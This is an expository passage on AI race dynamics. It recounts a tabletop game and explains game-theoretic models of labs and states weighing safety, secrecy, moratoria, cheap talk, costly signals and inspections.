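China spent three points of hard power on a military attack against Alphabet and seven points of cyber power on damaging its servers and blocking an American response. Its public aim was to enforce the agreement. China's player writes that the attack protected international security but also served to weaken and contain the United States. Alphabet's violation gave him a moral justification that America's partners found hard to question. Alphabet's player was shocked, because neither government had punished the outside companies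 for their capabilities research before.

The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, and the attempt failed. In the slides, a die succeeds on a five or a six. If one unit of talent meant one die, Alphabet had a one-in-three chance, and four units would have given it about an 80 percent chance of at least one success. Even if it had succeeded, Alphabet would still have had to find out whether the system was safe.

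The United States also tried to submit to Chinese leadership, but the game master gave a populist president little chance of getting this through, and the roll failed. The US player says this happened before Alphabet's attempt, and that his team then defended Alphabet while it rolled. The game master mentions the failed bill in Congress after Alphabet's attempt. He also describes an American nuclear strike on China's technology companies and cyber forces, but the US player does not mention it.

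China's cyber forces were too widely distributed for the strike to destroy them, and China gained a decisive advantage. With no rival left to fear, the China team, which had deceived the others most thoroughly, spent years checking the safety of CAIS before deploying it. A roll of a ten-sided die determined that the system was safe, and China used it to establish global communist rule.

### A game that nobody could win together

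The US player complained that one team could win or all could lose, but they could not all win together. The slides encourage collaboration but list no shared victory, and only one team can hold a three-point lead in a given power. He wanted a version of the game in which everyone could aim for a shared victory.

Suppose a team values winning at 1, a rival's victory or a game without a winner at 0, and a disaster for everyone at −1. A gamble with a 40 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of disaster is worth 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2. Keeping a treaty to the end is worth 0, because nobody wins, so the team will take the gamble. If the rules counted a treaty that lasted to the end as a victory for all, worth 0.5 to each team, the team would do better to keep it.

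A team that feared disaster more would also keep the treaty, because with disaster valued at −3, the gamble is worth −0.2. The US player saw that he could care so much about the world's survival that he no longer minded who won, but he felt he should not play that way in a game meant to be fun and competitive. He backed Alphabet's attempt, and afterwards wondered whether he had really played Russian roulette with the fate of the world.

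The option of a shared victory might have done less to restrain China. A team with a 90 percent chance of winning through its cyber lead, and little risk of disaster, would rather try to win alone than accept a shared victory worth 0.5. It would cooperate only if sharing were worth almost as much as winning alone, or if the treaty had kept it from getting so far ahead. The option would therefore have been most useful in the early turns.

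The rules were harsher than reality in this respect, because a real treaty that prevented a catastrophe would benefit all its members, whether or not anyone called the result a victory.

### How much weight one game can bear

These accounts are unusually frank about motives, but they rely partly on memory. Alphabet's player wrote his account a few days after the game and warned that some details might be wrong or out of order. The game master called it the most interesting and entertaining game he had run since play moved online, so it was probably not typical. The game also took place during the period covered by the study of 43 games and may be one of them, so it may not be independent evidence for that study's findings.

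The game master also influenced the decisive moment. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the game master told him in a private call that other countries would condone military force. Without that remark, Alphabet might have made its attempt at full strength.

The game is not evidence of how a Chinese government would behave. The person playing China thought that his public gestures resembled real Chinese diplomacy, but that he had been too calculating about foreign influence and that real officials care more about keeping their positions at home. He may also have known the other players well enough to predict that they would cooperate, whereas governments rarely know each other that well.

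One game also cannot show how often treaties fail or whether any of the remedies would have saved this treaty. To test the effect of a shared victory, organizers could run many games with and without it, keep the other rules the same, and assign players to the two versions at random.

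## Race models in which capability is secret

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race, in which the danger can increase when teams learn about their rivals' capabilities, or even their own. China's hidden lead in the game described above suggests the opposite, that rivals would be safer if each knew how strong the others were.

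### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which Armstrong and colleagues assume will be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team cannot change c, but it chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

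The winner then runs its system, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the other teams' systems never run. With μ at 1, for example, a team with capability 0.8 that chooses safety level 0.6 scores 0.2, while a rival with capability 0.5 that chooses safety level 0.2 scores 0.3. The weaker team wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

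Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much skipping precautions can help a team. Giving up every precaution adds at most 1 to its score. That will rarely make up for a lack of capability if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but almost always will if they range from 0 to 0.1.

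Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium of this race. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, with each team reducing its safety a little in response to the others' reductions.

### What changes when the teams know more

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. A lab may know exactly how many researchers and computers it has, for example, without knowing how hard advanced AI is to build. The teams are then in identical positions, so they choose the same s and each wins half the time.

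If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s to it, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e) on average, so the team gains se from each additional win. But in the half of all races that it would have won anyway, its system is now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so se/μ = 1/2 and s = μ/(2e). With μ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 1/2.

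Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability c wins with probability c/μ, so lowering its safety by ε reduces its expected payoff by εc/μ. A weak team seldom wins, so it loses little by taking more risk. If both teams set safety at some fraction k of their capability, their scores are (1 − k)c. These scores are closer together than the capabilities, so a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher. The team gains se × ε/((1 − k)μ) from this. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives k = 1/(1 + e), so at e = 1 each team chooses s = c/2.

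The more capable team always wins under this rule. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 2/3. A team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of 1/2, the same as every team chose when it knew nothing, and all weaker teams choose lower levels.

If both teams know both capabilities, the result depends on the stronger team's lead, Δ. To win, the weaker team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety s, overtaking it is worth at most s − Δ to the weaker team, while letting it win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that much safety, up to a maximum of 1, without giving its rival a reason to overtake it. At e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. If capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, the average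 lead is 1/3, so the probability of disaster is again 2/3.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues confirm these three results. The table adds two other cases.

| Range of capability (μ) and enmity (e) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

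Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues write that, at the highest enmity, it is safer for teams to keep their capabilities private than to disclose them. For two teams, however, their formulas give the same risk either way when μ is at most 1, and privacy is safer only when μ is above 1. At lower enmity, disclosure can reduce the risk.

These differences arise because a race is dangerous for different reasons in each condition. When capabilities are private, a race is dangerous if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. When capabilities are public, it is dangerous if the teams are close in capability, however strong they are. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

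Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, and μ and e at 1, the risk is 80 percent without information and 83 percent in the other two conditions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which fragmenting the industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, more teams make a weak winner less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

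### Enmity as a private goal

A lab that says it wants safe AI for everyone, whoever builds it, is claiming an enmity of zero. If that were true, it would choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing by winning. Enmity represents the private payoff that conflicts with this stated aim. A team with an enmity of 0.5 has a dual objective, since it would much rather see a rival succeed than cause a disaster, but would also much rather succeed itself.

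This goal is private only in that it belongs to the team. All the teams have the same enmity and know it, so the model leaves out uncertainty about motives.

Enmity may have no visible effect for a long time. With μ at 1 and no information about capabilities, a team chooses complete safety if its enmity is 0.5 or less, so an observer could not distinguish it from a team with no enmity. If each team then learns its own capability, and this team's is 0.6, it lowers its safety from 1 to 0.4, although its motives haven't changed. A lab's caution while nobody knows how to build advanced AI is therefore weak evidence that it will stay cautious once it has a better idea of its chances.

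Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. A merger would also reduce the number of teams.

### Disclosing capability and verifying conduct

Publishing the results of capability tests would reveal c, while inspecting a team's precautions would reveal s. A rival that learns c knows how much safety it must give up to win, whereas verifying s can give both teams a reason not to give up any.

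Suppose two teams each know only their own capability, with μ and e at 1, and agree on complete safety. A team with a capability of 0.4 would win 40 percent of the time, so the agreement is worth 0.4 to it. Without the agreement, it would win just as often but with a safety level of only 0.2, so the race would be worth 0.08. Every team with any chance of winning does better under the agreement and can see this without revealing its capability.

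But a promise alone would not be enough. If the rival kept to complete safety, the team with a capability of 0.4 could secretly lower its safety to 0.7. Its chance of winning would rise from 40 to 70 percent, and the race would be worth 0.49 to it instead of 0.4. The agreement needs inspectors who can detect this, or a penalty larger than 0.09 for a team the inspectors are sure to catch.

An inspector can seldom learn about a lab's precautions without learning something about its capability. For example, anyone who checks whether a lab has properly tested its strongest model will learn that the model exists. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy about capability can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Their result is a reason to be careful about disclosure when nothing restrains the teams, but it is a poor argument against inspections.

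### When luck can decide the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the slightest lead guarantees victory. Disclosure is so dangerous for two evenly matched teams because each can win by being slightly less careful than the other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a model of two states, where a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on a number m, called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

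Emery-Xu and colleagues found that complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing one's own capability. But disclosing both capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart and harder if they discover they are close. When luck plays a large part, close rivals gain little by cutting corners on safety, so the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm.

In the example they plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, disclosure is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning. Even without luck, disclosure does little harm in this example, because the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the risk at about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are private or public. The case for secrecy therefore depends on small leads being decisive, and it is stronger when the range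 of capabilities is large.

Decisiveness may change as a technology matures, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. Once the estimates converged, the United States spent heavily to build a bomb quickly. If AI develops similarly, openness about capability might be useful early on and become riskier once everyone can see what it takes to win.

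They also apply the model to two Cold War races. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev's boast was cheap talk, so the Americans had to guess Soviet strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviets had demonstrated that strength. In the satellite race, by contrast, the Soviet Union did demonstrate its capability by launching Sputnik. The United States was close behind and launched its own satellite four months later.

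The two examples fit the model, but the fit depends on treating the space race and the missile race as separate. Sputnik went up in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and the same two governments were competing in closely related technologies. Someone who treated the two as a single race could not say whether Soviet capability was public or private, or whether the gap was large or small. The missile race was also mainly a build-up of weapons, so we can learn little from it about how many precautions engineers gave up for speed.

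Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, which fits a race in which every competitor runs dangerous tests. Safety then becomes a public good. With this change, the safety level given by the formula falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent, if both states affect the risk equally, neither knows either's capability, small leads are decisive, and μ and enmity are both 1.

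The effect of a large lead also depends on the model's assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it always makes the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that decide whether to deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker state holds back unless it catches up. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of the paper found that a larger gap between the rivals increases the risk when hostility is high.

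### When a secret lead becomes visible after a delay

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses only once, so teams cannot respond to what their rivals do. Two companies that compete for years can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes this situation and finds that restraint is easier when companies are open about their capability.

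The two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. Safety research and institutions determine how much capability the world can handle, and they improve at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays within that limit. If it goes over, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

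The firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing together at speed g. Each is tempted to go faster, but if its rival would respond by racing too, the gain may not justify the danger. Whether the threat of a race deters the firms depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike beyond the safe limit. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing from an equal start. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between these limits, either can be an equilibrium, and each firm's best choice depends on how it expects the other to respond.

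With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 1/2, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.4 is therefore too low for pacing, even though two firms beyond the safe limit would face a 33 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time and an 86 percent chance within five. The firms race anyway because they discount future profits and count only their own losses in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

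Fudenberg and Koh then add secrecy. A firm keeps its newest model internal for a fixed period, the lag, and its rival sees the model only when the firm deploys it. During the lag, the firm can race unnoticed, and by the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot eliminate.

With the same values, a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm, measured against its initial profits. Racing is worth more the longer the rival takes to discover it: 0.345 if discovery is immediate, 0.382 if it takes 0.3 units of time and 0.410 if it takes a full unit. Firms can sustain pacing only if this lag is no longer than about 0.61 units. These values are illustrative, so they do not indicate how many months a real lab could keep a model secret without endangering an agreement.

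Shortening the lag does not help if the hazard is below the lower limit, and firms can sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is above the upper limit. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. Transparency therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because each firm must still expect the other to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside organization such as METR that would track their internal progress. Their suggestion differs from the earlier warning about disclosure because the two models treat capability differently. Armstrong and colleagues treat it as a matter of chance, so a team's high capability is not evidence of whether it has behaved well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability is the sum of a firm's past choices, so an evaluator who measures it can also verify the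 firm's conduct. If both firms agreed to advance at speed g and one is further ahead than that speed allows, it must have broken the agreement.

The model leaves out lucky discoveries, which may also help a lab advance quickly and which its rival could mistake for cheating. It also assumes that internal AI models create no danger before deployment and that the firms cannot speed up safety research by paying for it. If a secret AI model could cause a disaster inside the lab, a firm that raced in secret would face some of the danger earlier and might be less tempted to do so.

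### When self-interest supports a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that would greatly exceed human abilities in almost all economically relevant fields) often argue that a state does better by continuing development whatever its rival does. The four labs in the earlier example had the same kind of incentive to keep their resources. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this need not be true for superintelligence, even if states care only about themselves.

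Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to pause or race. A state that pauses accepts the delay needed for complete safety. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W plays much the same role as enmity. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. C can be as large as a state believes the loss from extinction or the collapse of civilization would be, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a catastrophe is never worse than a rival's victory at the highest enmity.

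In this example, two equally capable states race with W = 1, so each counts a rival's victory as worth nothing, and C = 2. Chance plays a fairly small part, equivalent to a decisiveness of 10. Each state expects the following results.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| State races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The state does best by matching its rival's choice to pause or race. If the rival pauses, racing would raise the state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, but the added risk of catastrophe outweighs that benefit. A mutual pause and a mutual race are therefore both stable, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Trust. With these payoffs, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will pause, and verification could provide that confidence.

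For equal states, a mutual pause is stable if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe victory, is at least 1.59. Below that, each state races whatever the other does. To pause even if its rival races, a state must put C at 8.86 or more.

The requirements are lower if winning matters less or luck matters more. If W falls to 0.7, a mutual pause needs a C of only 0.81. If W stays at 1 but the chance element doubles, the pause needs a C of 0.76. Roussel and colleagues describe this chance element as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one of the states always wins, so chance affects only which one. A state that seriously doubted whether anyone could build superintelligence would also have to consider how much it would give up by pausing if the pause turned out to be unnecessary.

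Unequal capability can break a moratorium that equal states would keep. With a capability gap of 0.2 and W at 1, the leader pauses if C exceeds 1.35, whatever its rival does, but the weaker state joins only if C is at least 3.56. When C is 2, therefore, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also took more risks when they were behind, although in that game unsafe choices increased only their own chance of a setback.

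This makes secret capability important, but the model assumes that both states know the gap between them. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain. That is plausible if two unequal states wrongly believe they are level, because learning the truth would give the weaker one a reason to race. But if two states are level and each fears it is behind, disclosure could save the moratorium.

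The strongest assumption is that if both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe. A pause that only postponed the danger would be worth less than 0.5 to each state. Each state also chooses only once, so neither can use a pause to prepare a sudden breakout.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than critics assume, citing public letters, polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. This evidence indicates growing concern, but they do not estimate C for any government, so it cannot show that the United States or China is near the threshold. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

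### When a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Its players are already racing to artificial general intelligence and must decide when to deploy it. Each expects its rival to deploy if it waits. A catastrophe would harm both players equally, whoever caused it, so each expects the same harm whether it deploys or waits, and its choice depends only on the benefits of being first rather than second. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

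A player's incentive to hold back alone depends on whether doing so reduces the total risk. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, two racing states face a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely, which lowers the total risk to 12.3 percent. The harm from a catastrophe, C, affects the state's decision only through this small reduction, so C has to reach 8.86 before the state would pause alone. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, the risk would be 15 percent either way, and the state would not pause alone however high C was.

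This logic does not apply to a mutual pause, because a state that breaks the pause creates a risk that did not exist before. Tan makes a similar distinction when he compares his work with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. He argues that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race in which the rival is already accelerating by default. To decide which model applies, a state must therefore judge whether its rival would stop.

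A larger shared danger does not deter the players in Tan's model, so he expects that accidents short of extinction would not stop them either. He proposes making the developer that deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, so that the loss no longer falls equally on everyone, and sharing the winner's gains, so that coming second is less bad. He expects verification to slow the race during development but make it unstable near the end, when one side could break out and deploy first. He argues that sharing the gains would reduce the temptation to do so.

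## Rivals who do not know each other's motives

The teams in the race models know how badly their rivals want to win, but real labs and governments have to guess, and a wrong guess can start a race between rivals who would both have preferred to pause.

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause or race without seeing the other's choice. Each is either cooperative or predatory, and only the lab itself knows which.

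| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperative lab races | 2 | 1 |
| Predatory lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Predatory lab races | 4 | 1 |

A predatory lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does, while a cooperative lab does best by matching its rival. If a cooperative lab believes its rival will pause with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q from pausing and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from racing. It should pause if q is above 1/2.

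If 10 percent of labs are predatory, the cooperative labs can all pause, because each sees a 90 percent chance that its rival will pause. They could also all race, if each expected the others to race. If 60 percent are predatory, the chance that a rival will pause is at most 40 percent, and every lab races. A few predatory labs therefore need not prevent a pause, as long as all the other labs are equally cooperative.

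### How a few aggressive players can make everyone arm

Rare aggressors are more dangerous when the other players differ in how readily they would race. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) analyzes two governments that each decide whether to build new weapons. Building costs a government c, which may be political or moral as well as financial, and each government knows only its own c. A government gains μ if it alone builds and loses d if only its rival does. If neither builds, both get 0.

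The loss d is greater than any government's cost, so a government builds if it is sure its rival will. A government whose cost is below μ builds regardless of what its rival does. All other governments most prefer the outcome in which neither side builds.

If a government thinks its rival will build with probability p, building is worth (1 − p)μ − c to it and not building is worth −pd. It therefore builds if c is less than (1 − p)μ + pd.

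Suppose that costs range evenly from 0 to 10, μ is 0.5 and d is 12. Then 5 percent of governments always build. Every government knows this, so each expects at least a 5 percent chance that its rival will build. Building then makes sense for any government with a cost below 1.075, about 11 percent of them. That raises the minimum chance that the rival builds to 11 percent and the cost limit to 1.74, so 17 percent of governments build. Repeating the calculation gives 25 percent, then 34, 44, 55, 69, 84 and finally 100. Both governments can work this out before either has built anything, and both will conclude that they have to arm.

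The exact requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or less. In the example, F(c) × d is 1.2c, so the condition holds. An arms race is then the only equilibrium, however small the share of governments that always build. If only one in a thousand did, the calculation would take more steps but give the same result.

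The chain breaks if the gap in costs is large enough. Suppose the same 5 percent always build, but every other government has a cost of at least 5. A 5 percent chance of facing an aggressor justifies building only at costs below 1.075, so nobody else builds. The first example has such a gap between its two kinds of lab. In a real race to advanced AI, how far racing spreads would therefore depend largely on labs that would rather not race but would need little provocation to start.

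A race also requires distrust on both sides. If everyone knew that one government's cost was 1.075 or more, that government could accept the 5 percent risk and not build. Knowing this, its rival would have no need to build either, unless the rival was one of the few governments that always build. In the example, 89 percent of governments have a cost that high. One lab could therefore prevent a race by making its own motives known, even if its rival's remained secret, but it would need a credible way to do so.

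### Why free messages can carry information

Each government can now send a non-binding message, known as cheap talk, before it decides whether to build. Every government wants its rival not to build, so it might seem that all of them would send the most reassuring message. The four labs' announcements in the earlier example failed for this reason.

Having aggressive governments identify themselves does not prevent an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain if all governments whose cost of arming is below some level say "Hawk" and all the others say "Dove". But they also find an equilibrium in which messages can prevent an arms race, with governments divided into three groups by cost.

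| Group | Cost of building | Message | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest | Dove | Always builds |
| Fairly tough | Somewhat higher | Hawk | Builds unless the rival also says Hawk |
| Normal | Highest | Dove | Builds only if the rival says Hawk |

Governments want their rivals not to build, but most also want to know what their rivals will do. A government that guesses wrong may end up unarmed against an armed rival or pay for weapons it did not need. Saying "Dove" gives a government the best chance that its rival will not build, but leaves it unsure what the rival will do. Saying "Hawk" leads to more arms races but removes that uncertainty, because two Hawks both refrain, while a Hawk and a Dove both build.

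A very tough government intends to build anyway, so it has little use for certainty about what its rival will do and says "Dove" to keep that rival unarmed. A normal government finds building expensive and says "Dove" to avoid arms races. A fairly tough government is less willing than a normal one to risk being the only one unarmed, because weapons cost it less, but it does not want to build against every rival. It values certainty enough to say "Hawk". The messages carry information even though they are free to send, because different governments value the responses differently.

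When both governments say "Dove", each learns that the other is either normal or very tough, but not fairly tough. This leaves a gap in the range of possible costs, like the one that broke the chain before. A normal government can then refrain from building if very tough governments are rare enough.

The following results come from solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the example. Costs and d stay the same, and a smaller μ means that governments that always build are rarer. Without messages, both governments would build in every case.

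| Governments that always build | Neither builds | Only one builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| 1% | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 12% | 3% |

The middle column shows the cases in which a normal government trusted a very tough one and was fooled. In the first row, 21 percent of governments are very tough, although only 5 percent would build whatever their rival did. The rest of the very tough governments build because they will not take the risk that normal governments take. Baliga and Sjöström show that some deception is unavoidable in any equilibrium where messages sometimes prevent an arms race, because a government that always builds will never warn its rival. Their example is the 1935 naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. The British thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he did not intend to keep the agreement.

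In this equilibrium, two governments that both say "Hawk" end up refraining. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. But the equilibrium depends on both sides understanding that a hawkish message can come from someone willing to make a deal. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, and labs with no history of negotiating with one another might well end up in that one.

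Talk also helps only if most players really prefer mutual restraint. If most of them value being first so much that they would race even against a rival they knew had paused, talking will not stop them. This is true of the players in Tan's model, who gain by deploying first whatever their rival does.

### Testing a rival with a smaller pause

A player can also try to earn trust through a costly signal, such as taking a risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation.

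Suppose only a quarter of labs are cooperative. No cooperative lab will then risk a long pause. But two labs could first try a shorter one, see whether the other paused, and then decide about the long pause. The trial's payoffs are the earlier payoffs multiplied by a number that represents its stakes. Cooperative labs go on to the long pause only if both labs paused in the trial.

The table gives a lab's expected total from both stages when its rival pauses in the trial if cooperative and races if predatory.

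| Stakes of the trial | Cooperative lab pauses in trial | Cooperative lab races in trial | Predatory lab pauses in trial | Predatory lab races in trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.63 | 2.13 | 1.88 |
| 0.8 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.35 | 2.40 |
| 1.2 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.65 | 3.10 |

In this example, the trial works if its stakes are between 0.75 and 1. At stakes of 0.8, cooperative labs pause and predatory labs race, so each lab learns which type the other is. At 0.5, a predatory lab pauses so that it can exploit its rival's trust later. At 1.2, even a cooperative lab finds the trial too risky.

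Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, report that in Kydd's model some level of stakes always separates cooperative players from predatory ones, however little the players trust each other at first. In the example, however, no trial can separate the labs if fewer than one in six is cooperative. The results differ because being trusted is worth more to a predatory lab than to a cooperative one in the example, but is worth the same to both types in the version of the model that Yoder and Haynes use. Kydd's optimism therefore depends on how much a predatory player can gain from being trusted, which could be a great deal in a race to advanced AI.

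Yoder and Haynes also tested the idea on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random, gave each one benign or hostile payoffs, and told both players the odds that the other was benign. Each pair played two rounds for small sums of money, and the stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much.

The signals worked as Kydd expected. Benign players sent less than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes but nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the stakes of the first had been intermediate, but even then the rate peaked at only slightly more than 40 percent. When the players knew that two thirds of them were benign, it peaked at 54 percent, although the theory predicted 100 percent.

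Many players were more suspicious than the odds justified. Benign players defected 43 percent of the time when cooperating would have been the better choice, given how the others actually played. In one case, they could expect $0.91 from cooperating in the first round and $0.65 from defecting.

Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that policymakers might act more rationally than students. But a lab director has far more to lose than a dollar, which could make misplaced trust more frightening. The experiment does not show which effect would be stronger, but it is a good reason to make a signal clearer than the theory requires.

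### What a signal must cost

Suppose that each lab in the earlier single-decision example can give up some of its payoff to be trusted. A lab can expect a cooperative rival to pause if the rival trusts it and to race otherwise. Being trusted is therefore worth 2 to a cooperative lab, which gets 3 instead of 1, and 3 to a predatory lab, which gets 4 instead of 1.

A signal that costs both labs the same cannot identify the cooperative one. A cooperative lab would pay up to 2 for it, but a predatory lab would pay up to 3. If the signal costs 2.5, only the predatory lab will send it. A lab that spends a large sum on a safety institute may therefore be showing only how much it wants others to trust it.

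Now suppose that a lab must accept an inspection to be trusted, and that the inspection lowers a cooperative lab's payoff by 0.5 and a predatory lab's by 3.5. The cooperative lab accepts because it still gains 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. The predatory lab would end up with 3 − 3.5, a loss of 0.5, so it refuses. Cooperative labs would also accept and predatory labs refuse any other inspection that lowers a cooperative lab's payoff by less than 2 and a predatory lab's by more than 3.

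The costs can differ this much because the predatory lab is hiding a secret training run. Each lab loses 0.5 in staff time and disruption, but inspectors who find the run also take away the 3 that the predatory lab hoped to gain. If they might miss it, the lab's expected cost is lower, and it will accept the inspection unless they have a better than five in six chance of finding the run. Inspectors might also learn how capable the lab's models are, which can make a race more dangerous.

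Both labs may have to decide whether to agree to inspection before either knows if the other is cooperative or predatory. If the rival is cooperative with probability t, trust is worth only 2t to a cooperative lab, because a predatory rival will race anyway. When t is below 1/4, this is less than the 0.5 that a lab loses by being inspected, so even a cooperative lab will refuse. When distrust is this severe, a refusal therefore does not prove that a lab has bad motives.

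A penalty for racing can also secure a pause, without anyone having to learn the labs' motives. Suppose both labs accept a penalty of 1.2. A predatory lab then gets 2.8 by racing against a rival that pauses, less than the 3 it gets by pausing. If the rival races, the predatory lab gets −0.2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Both kinds of lab therefore pause, whatever they expect the other to do. Any penalty above 1 is enough, whereas a signal exposes a predatory lab only if sending it would lower that lab's payoff by more than 3. However, the penalty requires someone who can detect racing and impose the penalty.

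### Signals in AI policy

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the theory of costly signals to AI. They distinguish four kinds of signal by when the sender incurs the cost.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public commitment to test models |
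| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, whatever it does | Continuing verification, or accounting for the AI chips in data centers |
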